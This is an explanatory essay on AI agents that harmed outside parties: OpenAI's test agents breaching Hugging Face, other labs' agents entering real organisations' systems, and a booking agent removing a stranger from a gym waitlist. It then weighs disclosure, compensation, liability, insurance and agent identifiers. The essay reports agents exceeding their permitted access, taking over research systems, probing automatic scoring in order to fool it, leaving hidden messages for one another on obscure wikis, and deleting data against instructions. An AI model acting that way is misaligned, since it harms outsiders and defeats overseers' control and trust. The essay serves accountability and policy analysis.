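| Google, three cases | May | Google knew by July | Unclear | 18 September, after a newspaper asked |

Most of these dates come from the companies themselves. The dates for Google and RubyGems, a service that distributes software written in the Ruby programming language, come from Willison's *20 posts tagged “accidental-cyberattacks”* (2026), a software developer's running list of such incidents.

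### How Hugging Face learned who had attacked it

Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, noticed the intrusion itself and stopped it. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, the company said that an autonomous AI agent had carried out the attack and that it didn't know which model the agent ran on. It had reported the intrusion to law enforcement, and it advised users to replace their access tokens. The first apology came from Hugging Face, the victim of the attack, which wrote that it was "sorry for any disruption this caused".

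OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, contacted Hugging Face the next day. It was a customer and wanted to know whether the break-in had affected its own data.

On 19 July an alert at OpenAI flagged odd activity in the company's research systems, which nothing yet linked to Hugging Face. The next day staff found Hugging Face login details among files that agents had stored in a stranger's account on a third company's service, and they contacted Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's technical report, published in August, three things matched:

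- Hugging Face had already replaced two of those login details because of its own intrusion.
- The same storage account had come up in Hugging Face's investigation.
- So had the name of an OpenAI server.

Hugging Face therefore had a clue to the attacker's identity in its own records, but the two companies could not be confident of what it meant until they compared what they had found. If either had kept poor records, the attack might have remained unexplained.

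OpenAI told Hugging Face that day and the public on 21 July, when it wrote that the incident was "driven by a combination of OpenAI models" (OpenAI, 2026). This acknowledgment was much plainer than Cruise's first statements.

Other parts of the statement were less frank. The headline said the two companies "partner to address security incident", and the text thanked Hugging Face but didn't apologise to it. OpenAI also wrote that its security team had discovered the activity internally. That was true of the alert on 19 July, but a reader could easily conclude that OpenAI had noticed the intrusion before Hugging Face did. Reuters reported that OpenAI learned of the intrusion only after Hugging Face had contained it and gone public. OpenAI replied that the story contained inaccuracies but didn't specify them, according to CTech's *OpenAI uncovers more rogue AI incidents as scrutiny of frontier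 models intensifies*. The dates in OpenAI's August report support Reuters on the main point.

The first statement also left out what data the agents had accessed and for how long, as The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* pointed out. The August report provided much of this information. The agents had obtained login details and limited internal data, and had copied four private code repositories.

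That report also described earlier warnings. In late May an OpenAI team saw agents going beyond their permitted access. On 27 June a security alert led staff to one of the tests, and the people on call advised that the test didn't need to stop. On 5 July the company found that agents had taken control of part of its own research systems. It made some fixes and resumed the tests two days later. OpenAI now accepts that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". According to CyberScoop, the company concluded that the incident was as much a failure of alignment (getting models to do what people intend) as of security.

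These warnings make it hard to argue that the harm to Hugging Face fell into a responsibility gap. By 7 July the company had good evidence that its agents would break rules to finish a task, and people there decided to let the tests continue.

### Anthropic went looking

Anthropic began its own search on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's statement. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which its Claude models had entered the real systems of three organisations. The company stopped all such tests on the first day, had identified the three cases by the second, and sent notices on Monday 27 July. It reached two of the organisations, neither of which had noticed anything. It published its account on 30 July while still trying to reach the third.

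Anthropic was right to tell the victims first, giving them three days to check their systems before the news came out. In the most serious case, Claude had taken login details and reached a database containing several hundred rows of real data. The owner might never have found out if Anthropic hadn't looked.

Anthropic also dealt well with shared fault between companies, which often delays redress. Irregular, an outside testing firm, had provided the test environments, which were unsafe because of a misunderstanding between the two companies. Anthropic wrote that it was approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone". This is close to what Kiener recommends when many parties are answerable, but the promise covers fixes rather than losses. Anthropic said it was working with the two affected organisations to "remediate" but did not mention payment.

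The count of three organisations may also leave some people out. In one case, software that an agent had released ran on 15 outside computers. One belonged to a security company, which is among the three, but Anthropic's account doesn't mention anyone notifying the owners of the other 14.

Anthropic's search also missed a case. To work quickly, the company had used AI agents to go through the records, and they overlooked a batch. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought* reports that Anthropic found this fourth case, from January, while collecting records in August for METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models. By then about seven months had passed. Anthropic has since notified those affected, probably because preparing for the outside review made it look again.

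Searching old records is expensive. By early August OpenAI had examined more than 7 billion logs, using 3 million hours of processor time. Forlini (2026), in *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis*, put the cost at $4 million to $15 million. Much of that search might have been unnecessary if someone had been monitoring the agents at the time. Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, told Forlini he was "not really sure" why an AI company wouldn't monitor its agents constantly. Anthropic had live monitoring, but because of the misunderstanding with Irregular it wasn't set up to catch this problem.

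### The cases that outsiders revealed

Irregular's tests also led to incidents at OpenAI, Meta and Google, according to Willison's list. OpenAI had published its case by 5 August. Meta confirmed one that day, after a news site reported it. Google confirmed three on 18 September, after *The Wall Street Journal* asked about them, although it had known since July.

Google's reason for not disclosing the intrusions was that its model hadn't harmed the three companies and had stopped each intrusion as soon as it determined that the target was real. That is a fair argument against a press release, but a poor reason not to tell the companies, which would want to find the weakness in their systems and decide for themselves whether they had been harmed.

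Other organisations disclosed incidents that were no worse. One of Anthropic's models also stopped when it identified its target as real, and Anthropic reported that case with the others. The UK government's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models, found that agents in its own tests had targeted real people and organisations between 25 and 28 July. The attempts failed, and the institute knew of no real-world harm, but it still published a detailed report by 5 August.

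OpenAI's agents attacked RubyGems in May. The public learned of it in mid-September from three researchers, Spencer Kitts, Thomas Larsen and Sydney Von Arx. A week earlier, they and a colleague had revealed that OpenAI's agents had been leaving messages for one another on little-used public wikis, including a German one.

OpenAI gave general reasons for its silence over the wikis but, according to Fortune (2026), didn't say what it had known about the German wiki or when. It described the episode as similar to misbehaviour it had already disclosed, and argued that the industry has no standard for reporting such incidents. It told ITPro that it was reviewing the most serious cases first and was "developing a framework to share soon". By early December there was no clear public sign of that framework.

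OpenAI has a point about standards. Companies see models misbehave constantly during training, mostly in ways that affect nobody outside, and it isn't obvious which episodes the public needs to hear about. The reporting laws don't settle that question either. Constantin (2026) noted in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* that Europe's rules may not cover a model that a company only uses internally.

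A company doesn't need an industry standard to tell a website's owner that its agents have been altering the site. OpenAI had already shown that it could warn outsiders quickly. On 6 July, it reported a flaw in another company's software to that company, a day after finding that its agents had exploited it. Security researchers have long had a custom of reporting flaws to the people who can fix them, and a similar custom of telling people when they have been harmed would solve most of the problem.

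### What Hugging Face asked for

In late July Delangue publicly asked OpenAI to release the agents' "traces", the records of what they had done, and to commit $100 million worth of computing power to help Hugging Face's community build defences against cyberattacks (The Next Web, *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it*). OpenAI was still working on its technical report when he posted the request, according to Ticong (2026) in *Hugging Face CEO Asks OpenAI for Agent Traces, $100M Compute*.

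Neither demand was for damages. Delangue said on 31 July that the two companies were having "good conversations" and that he didn't want to sue, but he described Hugging Face as a "tiny startup" of about 200 people without the legal resources to do so (Novak (2026), in *Hugging Face Doesn’t Want to Sue OpenAI. It Does Want $100 Million*). His reluctance to sue therefore doesn't show that he thought Hugging Face had no claim, and a victim that can't afford a lawsuit has little power to insist on anything.

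The request for traces fits the UN's category of satisfaction, which includes publishing the truth. In CBS News' *Transcript* (2026), Delangue explained that traces show what the engineers asked the agents to do and each step the agents took, so they can show whether a person, the system or the AI made the mistake. Anyone deciding who should answer for the harm needs the same information. Delangue also called for mandatory disclosure of cyberattacks by AI agents so that others could learn from them.

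The computing power would have been a form of collective repair, like the Dutch government's projects in Hawija. It would have strengthened many organisations that agents might attack next, but done little for the other people whose accounts the agents had used. It also suited Hugging Face's interests, since the company hosts open models (which anyone can download and run) and was a founding member of an industry alliance that promotes them for cyber defence.

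OpenAI chose to run the tests, so it owed Hugging Face an apology and repair of its losses whatever caused the agents to escape. The Next Web argued that what OpenAI owed depended on the cause. If an engineer had set up the test badly, OpenAI owed an apology. If the agents had escaped without human error, the whole industry had a new problem and might need a fund. This division seems too neat, but the cause does matter more for the fund, because a danger that every AI company creates is a reason for all of them to contribute to defences.

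OpenAI partly met the first demand. It gave two independent groups, METR and Redwood Research, about 1,300 transcripts covering 7 to 13 July, including the models' written reasoning. The groups published a 91-page analysis on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's own 37-page report, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. But researchers in general didn't get the traces, and OpenAI's report omitted the instructions its staff had given the agents. Delangue had listed those instructions first among the things traces should show.

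The outside analysis was still useful because it corrected OpenAI's first account. In July, OpenAI had said that the agents attacked Hugging Face to find the answers to a test. METR and Redwood found that the agents could already produce answers and were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scoring worked so that they could fool it. OpenAI might have reached the same conclusion by investigating itself, but outsiders would have had less reason to believe it.

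On the second demand, OpenAI doesn't appear to have publicly committed the $100 million by early December. It did give Hugging Face access to a programme that lets approved defenders use its models with fewer restrictions. That was relevant to the attack because the commercial models Hugging Face first tried had refused to analyse the intruder's code.

In September OpenAI announced a much larger programme, with $1 billion in credits, model access, training and technical support over six months. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts $1bn behind cyber defence for water utilities and community banks* lists nonprofits and open-source maintainers among the intended recipients, so some of Hugging Face's community may benefit. But OpenAI presented the programme as help for organisations that can't afford its tools, rather than as amends for the attack. It also hadn't said how large a discount the $1 billion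 represents. The programme may do more for public safety than Delangue's proposal would have. It is still a weak form of redress because, like unexplained aid to a bombed town, it doesn't acknowledge the harm.

### The case for careful disclosure

By 24 July AI executives were demanding more details, and OpenAI replied that it would publish a technical report once its review was complete (Fortune (2026)). It published updates on 28 and 29 July, and two employees described the incident at a security conference on 5 August. Many people praised the company's candour after the talk, according to Forlini. OpenAI published the full report three weeks after the talk.

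There were good reasons to release the information in stages. Early findings can be unreliable, as the mistaken explanation of the agents' motive shows, and a longer first statement would probably have contained more errors. Naming the software with the security flaw on 21 July might also have helped attackers exploit the flaw against others. OpenAI named the software a week later.

*Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (Chan, 2026) reports that the company promised to release one lightly edited transcript within a week but held back the rest, partly to protect the organisations involved, which it didn't name. The UN principles similarly call for full disclosure of the truth only where it wouldn't cause victims further harm. A company that has just learned of an intrusion may not want its customers to read about it before it has fixed the weakness. Asking each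 victim would be better still, since one might prefer publicity, as Hugging Face did.

These reasons all concern how much to tell the public, and they don't justify delay in telling a known victim. In the two best-documented cases, the companies didn't delay much. OpenAI informed Hugging Face on the day it made the connection, and Anthropic sent its notices three days after identifying its first three cases, with a weekend in between. Most of the lost time came before the companies identified the cases, when nobody was looking for harm.

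Withholding records is also safe only if the company preserves them. In early August, 15 state attorneys general led by Iowa's Brenna Bird wrote to OpenAI, telling it to preserve all material "relating in any way" to the intrusion, including the agents' use of other accounts and services (MLex, *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials related to Hugging Face*, 2026). They also asked OpenAI to protect whistleblowers and halt the tests until it could show that it could run them safely (Iowa Attorney General, 2026). Alabama followed with a subpoena on 24 August (Alabama Attorney General, 2026).

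The request to preserve records may be the most useful of these steps for victims. The plaintiffs in the Benavides case knew there had been a crash, so they could ask Tesla for the data. Someone who doesn't know that an agent used their account can't ask the company to keep the evidence. By including other accounts and services, the attorneys general protected people whom nobody had yet identified. Their letter covers only one incident, so companies that run agents should have to keep such records routinely.

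### Victims with nobody to investigate

Unlike the people affected by these incidents, PocketOS's founder had chosen the agent that deleted his data and could ask it what it had done. Hugging Face had some advantages over other outsiders. OpenAI was already its customer, and it had the staff to reconstruct more than 17,000 recorded actions, the equipment to run an open AI model for the analysis, and help from outside specialists.

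Wikimedia, the foundation behind Wikipedia, was also able to investigate. After the reports about other wikis, it checked its own sites and found edits by OpenAI's agents, failed attempts to exploit a note-taking tool and hundreds of thousands of data queries. The edits seem to have begun on 12 May, but the foundation didn't report them until October. If an organisation of that size can miss the activity for nearly five months, a smaller one has little chance of noticing it.

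Reuters found that OpenAI's agents had left messages on ten more websites, according to ITPro. They included a high-school teacher's chemistry site and the personal pages of technology workers in Poland. The harm was slight, closer to spam than to a break-in. But a teacher who finds strange comments on a chemistry page will probably delete them, and they may be the victim's only evidence.

A company may also notify the service involved but not the person affected. OpenAI found that its agents had used four accounts on four other services during the Hugging Face attack, and said it would notify the services' owners, but it didn't mention the account holders. Their login details were already exposed on the internet, so they urgently needed to change them, but they may have found out only if the services told them.

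One remedy would be for AI companies to run a shared enquiry desk. Hugging Face and OpenAI identified OpenAI's involvement by comparing records, and the desk would let the owner of a small website do a simple version of this. The owner would submit the time of the activity and a few lines from the server's log. Each company would check these against its own records of where its agents had been, and would have to answer within a fixed time.

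The method would sometimes fail. Agents can work through other people's services, as some did in the Hugging Face attack, so the address in a victim's log may lead to a third party. A company might also wrongly deny that an agent was its own, though outside evaluators who already have access to its records could check a sample of those denials. A desk of this kind would give the teacher with the odd comments somewhere to ask, but it helps only people who suspect something, so it can't replace the companies' duty to search their own logs and tell whoever they find there.

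## Redress for many small losses: who pays and how claims are handled

A shared enquiry desk could tell a small website's owner whose agent had altered the site. The owner would then have to decide whether to make a claim, which isn't worth the trouble for most small losses.

Suppose a company's booking agent makes an error that costs a million people $40 each. Finding the right form, digging out a receipt and chasing a reply takes time worth $60, so anyone who claims ends up $20 worse off than someone who doesn't. If 5% claim anyway, mostly because they are angry, the company pays $2 million for $40 million of harm. The claimants use $3 million worth of time to get that money, so the victims as a group are $1 million worse off than if there had been no claims process. The company could instead refund the full $40 million automatically, at a processing cost of $2 per person, or $2 million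 in total.

A claims rate of 5% is realistic. In 2019 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) reviewed consumer class action settlements and found that, in the median case, 9% of the people notified made a claim. The average weighted by the number of people notified was 4%.

Low claim rates also weaken deterrence. Suppose a $5 million safeguard would have prevented the error. The safeguard is clearly worth having, and a company that expected to pay $42 million for the error would buy it, but if it expects to pay only $2 million, it saves money by leaving the safeguard out. An operator that considers only its own costs will spend at most c × H to prevent a harm of size H, where c is the share of the harm it pays for. Here c is 0.05, so the company will not buy any safeguard that costs more than a twentieth of the harm.

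In theory, a court could fix this by multiplying each payment by 1/c, which is 20. Each claimant would then get $800 for a $40 loss, so nearly everyone would claim and the bill would reach $800 million. A regulator could instead fine the company the missing $38 million, which deters well but still leaves 950,000 people with nothing.

They would probably include many of the people who struggle most with forms, as with the Robodebt settlement. If the error was an overcharge, the company keeps $38 million that belongs to other people.

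### When automatic refunds don't work

Automatic payment needs a list of victims and a rough idea of what each one lost. A booking company usually has both, but an outsider's agent may not. At the gym in Australia, the agent had only a string of letters and numbers to identify the stranger it had removed. The booking company could presumably match that string to a person, so a refund would need the two sides to share records.

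Losses can also differ from person to person. Suppose 900,000 of the million people lost $10 and the other 100,000 lost $310. The total is still $40 million, but a flat $40 overpays most people by $30 and underpays the others by $270. It would be better to pay everyone $10 automatically and let people claim anything more they lost. For someone owed another $300, a claim is worth making even if it takes $60 of their time.

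Some losses are too small to justify the cost of processing them individually. If each person lost $1 and processing cost $2 per person, a credit on the next bill or a payment to a relevant charity would make more sense.

### Who answers for the gym agent?

Somebody also has to accept responsibility for the error, and each party involved can argue that it lies with someone else. Andrew, the gym member, ran his agent on OpenClaw, free open-source software for building agents, with Anthropic's Claude as the model. He was fourth on the waiting list and the stranger was first. The Next Web's *An AI agent deleted a stranger from a gym waitlist* reports that by the time Andrew asked about moving up, the agent had already removed the stranger while testing what it could do.

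| Party | What it could argue | The reply |
|---|---|---|
| Andrew, the user | He never asked the agent to remove anybody | He let it loose on a real booking system and asked it for a place he had no normal way to get |
| Whoever built OpenClaw | They give away a general tool and knew nothing about the gym | They decided what the tool lets a model do without asking first |
| Anthropic, the model's developer | It didn't build OpenClaw, and had cut its subscribers off from it in April | Its model chose the action, and only Anthropic can retrain the model |
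| The booking company | Someone else's agent interfered with its system | Its system let one customer cancel another's place |
| A cloud provider, if Andrew used one | It only rents out computers | It can switch off an agent after a complaint |

No company deployed this agent, so Andrew was both user and deployer. If the gym had offered the agent to its members, the gym would have been much more responsible.

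Hayden Delaney, an Australian technology lawyer quoted by The Next Web, gives a similar list of candidates. He says liability would depend on what the user authorised, which risks anyone could reasonably have foreseen, and whether the conduct happened in trade or commerce. These are sensible questions, but dividing responsibility accurately nearly always costs more than a small loss is worth. A rule for small losses should therefore name a payer quickly, even if crudely, and leave the companies to argue about shares later.

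Lawmakers and courts have begun to reject some defences against liability. A new California law stops developers from arguing in civil cases that the AI system itself was responsible, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie (2026). In June 2026 a German court held Google liable for its AI search summaries and rejected the defence that users can check the answers themselves, according to Schneier's *AI and Liability* (2026). In July 2024 a federal court in California let a discrimination case proceed against Workday, whose software screens job applicants for employers. The Casualty Actuarial Society's *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents* reports that the court thought both Workday and the employer could be directly liable.

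The same article cites the law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, who think the law should hold the person or company behind an agent responsible because the agent has no intentions of its own. One version borrows the rule from employment law that an employer pays for an employee's wrongs. But the Institute for Law & AI's *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* objects that an employer is liable in this way only if the employee committed a tort (a civil wrong). An agent with no legal duties can't commit one, so a court would first have to pretend it was a person.

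### Strict liability or negligence?

Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, urged senators in September 2026 to make AI developers strictly liable, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). The main reason, as with driverless cars, is that victims can seldom prove what the company did wrong. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, adds that the leading developers are often best placed to bear primary responsibility, although companies that host and deploy models may deserve a share.

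Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), a model bill built on the argument about proof, is deliberately limited to catastrophes. It would apply only when a model causes at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, significant disruption to critical infrastructure or $1 billion in property damage, in one event or over 12 months. A million losses of $40 total $40 million, a twenty-fifth of the property damage threshold, and lost bookings may not count as property damage anyway. But the bill's point about proof applies at least as strongly to someone who lost $40 and will never hire an expert.

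Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios for *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* that courts are unlikely to impose strict liability under current law if they see AI as socially useful. Victims would then have to prove that a company was negligent in testing, releasing, monitoring or safeguarding its system. Calo thinks negligence liability can still push companies towards better testing, much as it has in computer security.

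The Trump administration also prefers existing law. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and former White House AI adviser David Sacks have argued that it would work better than new rules, according to *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026).

Under a negligence rule, careful companies aren't liable, and proving fault doesn't always require inside knowledge of the system. Lior points out that if a driverless car runs a red light, a court can infer fault without examining the software. A court could perhaps reason the same way about an agent that cancels a stranger's booking. The cancellation would suggest that somebody was careless, but the court would still have to determine which of the five parties it was.

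Courts in the United States and England rarely award damages in negligence for a purely financial loss that a stranger caused. For small losses, this is a bigger obstacle than proof, because a person who lost $40 could show exactly which engineer was careless and still have no claim. Strict liability might not help either unless the law that created it also covered financial loss.

### A default payer

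A default payer compensates the victim first and then recovers the money from whoever was at fault, as British insurers must when a car drives itself. The AI LEAD Act, a bill before the US Senate, contains a limited version of this arrangement. Victims could sue developers for defective design or failure to warn, and Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* notes that a court could sometimes infer that a design defect had caused the harm. A deployer could ask the court to drop it from the case if the developer is available and solvent, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems*. Otherwise, the deployer would take the developer's place.

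A second model bill, from the Future of Life Institute (2026), would let courts hold developers, distributors and deployers jointly and severally liable. A victim could then collect the whole sum from any one of them, and the companies would divide the cost according to how much each contributed to the harm.

It seems best for the business that operated the agent to pay small losses first, since it knows whom the agent dealt with and can pay within days. If the operator is a private person, as in the gym case, the duty to pay could fall on the company that sold access to the model. Anthropic would then compensate the stranger, and could recover the money from Andrew if he had been reckless or from the booking company for its insecure system.

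That is hard on Anthropic, which may have done little wrong in this case. It might respond by charging hobbyists more or refusing to serve them. Recovery can also fail against large developers, because they write contracts that pass liability to smaller customers, who can't test or repair the model. Both of the institute's bills would void such contracts. Without that protection, a default payer could easily be left bearing the loss.

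The payer also needs enough money to cover the losses. If the booking agent belongs to a start-up with $5 million, processing automatic refunds would take $2 million of that and leave $3 for each person who lost $40.

### Compulsory insurance

In 2017 the European Parliament suggested compulsory insurance for robots, backed by a fund for damage that no policy covered. The American law professor Gabriel Weil has since argued for requiring AI developers to carry liability insurance. A policy would keep money available for claims if a company fails. Insurers could also reward good design, for example by charging less for an agent whose actions people can reverse.

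Many insurers don't want to cover AI failures yet. Since January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, has offered them clauses that exclude generative AI harms from ordinary liability cover. The *Financial Times* reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked regulators for permission to exclude AI risks, including those from agents. A few specialists, such as Armilla and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, do sell cover for AI failures.

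Part of the difficulty is that insurers lack past claims from which to work out a price. The Casualty Actuarial Society mentions an OpenClaw agent that deleted the inbox of Summer Yue, a director at Meta's AI laboratory, and says insurers haven't settled how to price such risks.

Shared models cause a deeper problem, because one fault can lead to many claims at once. An insurer might have 1,000 business customers, each with a 1% chance every year of an agent error that costs $1 million. The expected cost is $10 million a year. If the errors are independent, the insurer will hardly ever pay more than $20 million in a year. But if all 1,000 businesses use the same model and a single fault affects them together, the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $1 billion in the other. The average is the same, but the insurer now needs access to $1 billion to be sure of paying every claim.

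If a government requires insurance that insurers refuse to sell, it effectively bans small companies. Requiring only a modest minimum level of coverage would avoid this. That minimum wouldn't pay for a catastrophe, but a $42 million refund bill is well within what insurers cover in other industries.

### No-fault funds: vaccines and accidents

A no-fault fund compensates people for a defined harm regardless of who was careless, usually with money from a levy on the industry. In 2018, the law professor Tracy Pearl proposed one for self-driving car crashes, drawing on the American programme for vaccine injuries.

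That programme opened in 1988, when lawsuits were driving vaccine makers out of the market. Its money comes from a tax of 75 cents for each disease that a dose protects against. If a person develops a listed injury within a set time after a listed vaccine, the programme presumes that the vaccine caused it. Other claimants have to prove that the vaccine caused their injury.

By 2025 the programme had decided about 25,000 claims and paid a little under half of them, for a total of more than $5 billion. In about 60% of the paid cases the government settled without concluding that the vaccine had caused the injury, so many families got money without an acknowledgment.

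The US vaccine injury compensation program has also been slow. The law gives officials 240 days to decide a claim, but in 2014 the US Government Accountability Office found that claims filed since 1999 had taken five and a half years on average. Claimants didn't have to prove fault, but many had injuries that weren't on the program's list, so they still had to prove that a vaccine was the cause.

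The injury's effects must also last more than six months, unless it led to death or an operation in hospital. Payments for pain and suffering are capped at $250,000, a limit that dates from the 1980s. Claims over Covid vaccines went to a separate programme with a one-year deadline, which had received more than 13,000 claims by 2025 and paid only a few dozen.

New Zealand's accident scheme is much broader and faster. Since 1974 it has covered almost anyone injured by accident there, including tourists, and in return they can't sue for compensation. It pays for treatment and, after the first week, 80% of lost earnings. The money comes from general taxes and from levies on employers, workers and vehicle owners. The scheme accepts well over 90% of roughly two million claims a year. It normally has 21 days to decide a simple claim and a few months for a complicated one. If it misses the deadline,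 the person is automatically covered. Automatic cover is a much better penalty for delay than the Dutch payments to parents, because it ends the wait and creates no extra claim to process.

The scheme turns down a much larger share of claims for injuries from medical treatment, where staff have to work out whether the treatment caused the harm. It also excludes most illness, damage to property and financial loss without an injury. The woman with the broken leg would be covered, but the stranger at the gym and the student with the false debt would get nothing.

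These records suggest that a no-fault fund works well only when the cause of the harm is obvious. Agent errors could meet that condition, since a log can record which agent cancelled a booking and when. Such clear evidence is rarely available for an injury like a broken bone.

The main objection to a shared fund is that it would do little to deter errors. Suppose 20 AI companies contribute equally to a fund, and it pays the $42 million for the booking error. The company at fault pays $2.1 million, almost exactly what it would have paid if 5% of the victims had claimed. The victims are much better off, but the $5 million safeguard still isn't worth buying for the company. To change that, the levy would have to rise steeply for companies whose agents cause more harm.

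A fund may be most useful as a last resort. In Britain, motor insurers jointly compensate people hurt by uninsured or untraced drivers. AI companies could do the same for people harmed by untraceable agents, while companies whose agents can be identified pay for those agents' errors.

### Class actions and refund orders

A lawsuit that costs $3 million makes no sense for one person who lost $40, but split among a million people it costs $3 each. Errors by agents often suit a class action because one fault affects everyone in the same way. The Workday case became a nationwide collective action in May 2025. Outsiders who never agreed to an AI company's terms have an advantage over customers, who have often agreed in the small print to settle disputes individually in private arbitration.

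Lawyers might take a quarter of a $40 million settlement, leaving $30 per person. That is tolerable if the money is sent automatically. If people have to claim it, the 4% claim rate applies again, and the case mostly punishes the company and pays the lawyers.

A regulator can skip that stage. In September 2025 Amazon agreed to pay $1.5 billion in refunds to settle the FTC's allegations that it had signed people up for Prime without proper consent. Customers who had joined through the disputed screens and barely used Prime were due up to $51 automatically, while others had to apply. This design is close to the best one for the booking error.

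But refund orders depend on a regulator with the power and the will to seek them. In 2021 the US Supreme Court took away the FTC's quickest way to get refunds. Ohm told senators that the FTC could still hold AI companies to account under its rules against unfair and deceptive practices. In October 2026 the White House's new AI task force told developers to take "swift, decisive action to remedy any and all harm". However, Eastland reports that it specified no consequences, and legal experts doubt that existing law gives the government enough power.

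### The bills in Congress

The American proposals of 2026 mostly concern large harms and lawsuits, and small losses get little attention.

Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy introduced a bill to make those who build and run AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking, as Graham (2026) reported in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*. It would amend the main American hacking law, which is hard to apply to machines because it often requires proof of intent. Operators would be liable for recklessness. Developers would be liable if they failed to take reasonable precautions and knew, or should have known, that their agent could hack, according to 葉 (2026), in *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*. The existing law generally allows lawsuits only for losses of at least $5,000. Unless the bill changes that threshold, people with smaller losses will depend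 on state attorneys general, who would also gain the power to bring cases under the bill.

Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). Of these proposals, it comes closest to covering the stranger's situation, but people would still have to go to court.

Two other efforts would create a duty of care, which is essentially negligence written into a statute. A discussion draft called the Trump America AI Act would apply the duty to both developers and deployers (Barnes & Thornburg, *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability*, 2026). Separately, Senate negotiators were discussing a duty of care together with a rule overriding state AI laws, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). Depending on its wording,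 that rule could remove protections such as California's ban on blaming the machine.

Some proposals offer companies immunity from lawsuits in return for outside audits and more openness. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Stick the Carrot and the Net* (2025) describes the argument that a company with no fear of lawsuits can be frank about its practices. Victims would bear their own losses under such a deal unless it included a fund to pay them.

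### Tracing the agent

None of these arrangements works if nobody knows whose agent caused the loss. The *2025 AI Agent Index* (Leon Staufer and colleagues, 2026) examined 30 agents and found that most had no documented practice of telling outsiders they were dealing with an AI. Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (2026) includes the complaint that nobody can verify who built the agents now running in American networks.

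*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Alan Chan and colleagues, 2025) makes the general case for identifiers that would connect an agent to the person or company behind it. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (Tobin South and colleagues, 2025) describes how this could work with the technology people already use to log in to one website through an account on another. The agent would carry a digital credential showing who had authorised it and what it was allowed to do. A booking site could then refuse a cancellation from an agent without permission to cancel, and would know whom to contact if something went wrong.

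Senator Mark Warner's discussion draft would take a similar approach. It was released in June 2026, according to DLA Piper's *Senator Warner's discussion draft on securing AI agents* (2026). A summary from the Office of Sen. Mark Warner (2026) describes an FTC registry of trusted agents and a duty to show other websites that an agent has valid authorisation. The AI LEAD Act addresses a simpler obstacle, the difficulty of serving legal papers on foreign developers. These developers would have to name someone in the United States who can receive the papers, and a public registry would list those names, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Section by Section AI LEAD Act*.

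Identifiers reduce privacy, because a credential that follows a person's agent from site to site also reveals where that person has been. One compromise is a system like car number plates, which anyone can read but only an official register can connect to a name. An agent could show each website a different number, and the registry would reveal the operator only to someone with evidence of harm. Large websites might also use identifiers to shut out rivals' agents. Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity in 2025, alleging that Perplexity's shopping agent had posed as an ordinary browser, and Perplexity accused Amazon of bullying a competitor.

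Open models are harder to cover because a user can remove the model's identifier and run it at home, where no company keeps a record. The Future of Life Institute's bill on catastrophic harm would hold the developer liable for foreseeable disasters for five years after release. Extending that rule to small losses could stop most developers from releasing open models, since they can't recall a copy or see what it does. It would be more reasonable for websites to limit what unidentified agents can do, for example by letting them read a timetable but not cancel a booking. Hobbyists would lose some convenience, and a determined intruder would get around the limit.

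### Logs, reversal and a person to ask

In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025), Carson Ezell, Xavier Roberts-Gaal and Alan Chan list what investigators need after an agent causes harm, including logs of the agent's activity, documents about the system and information about the tools it used. Each helps investigators distinguish between possible causes, such as a hidden instruction on a web page or a misunderstood request. In a supply chain, investigators also need to link records across systems because, as Hopkins and colleagues point out, one system's output often becomes another's input.

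Companies have to keep these logs long enough for people to bring claims. The EU's AI Act will require at least six months for high-risk systems, while the EU's revised product liability rules give people three years to sue after they learn of the harm, its cause and who is responsible. A company could obey the AI Act and still delete the evidence before most claims arrive. Keeping everything for years would create another privacy problem, since an agent's log may contain its user's messages and passwords. A claimant should get only the entries about their own account, and an independent examiner could see the rest if the company disputes the claim.

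Reversing an action quickly is better than compensating for it later. A person who gets their place in a class back within ten minutes has lost almost nothing, but nobody can restore that place once the class is over. The tools Chan and colleagues want developers and websites to build include rollbacks, which undo an agent's actions.

After the gym case, the journalist Graham Barlow began telling his own agents to take no irreversible action without asking. That is sensible, but the agent at PocketOS had broken a similar instruction, so a stronger approach is to put the check outside the agent. Arcade, a start-up that raised $60 million in June, sells software that tests each request against what the user is allowed to do. A website could also hold every cancellation by an agent for an hour and email the affected customer, who could object with one click. This would have protected the stranger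 without anyone having to work out who was liable.

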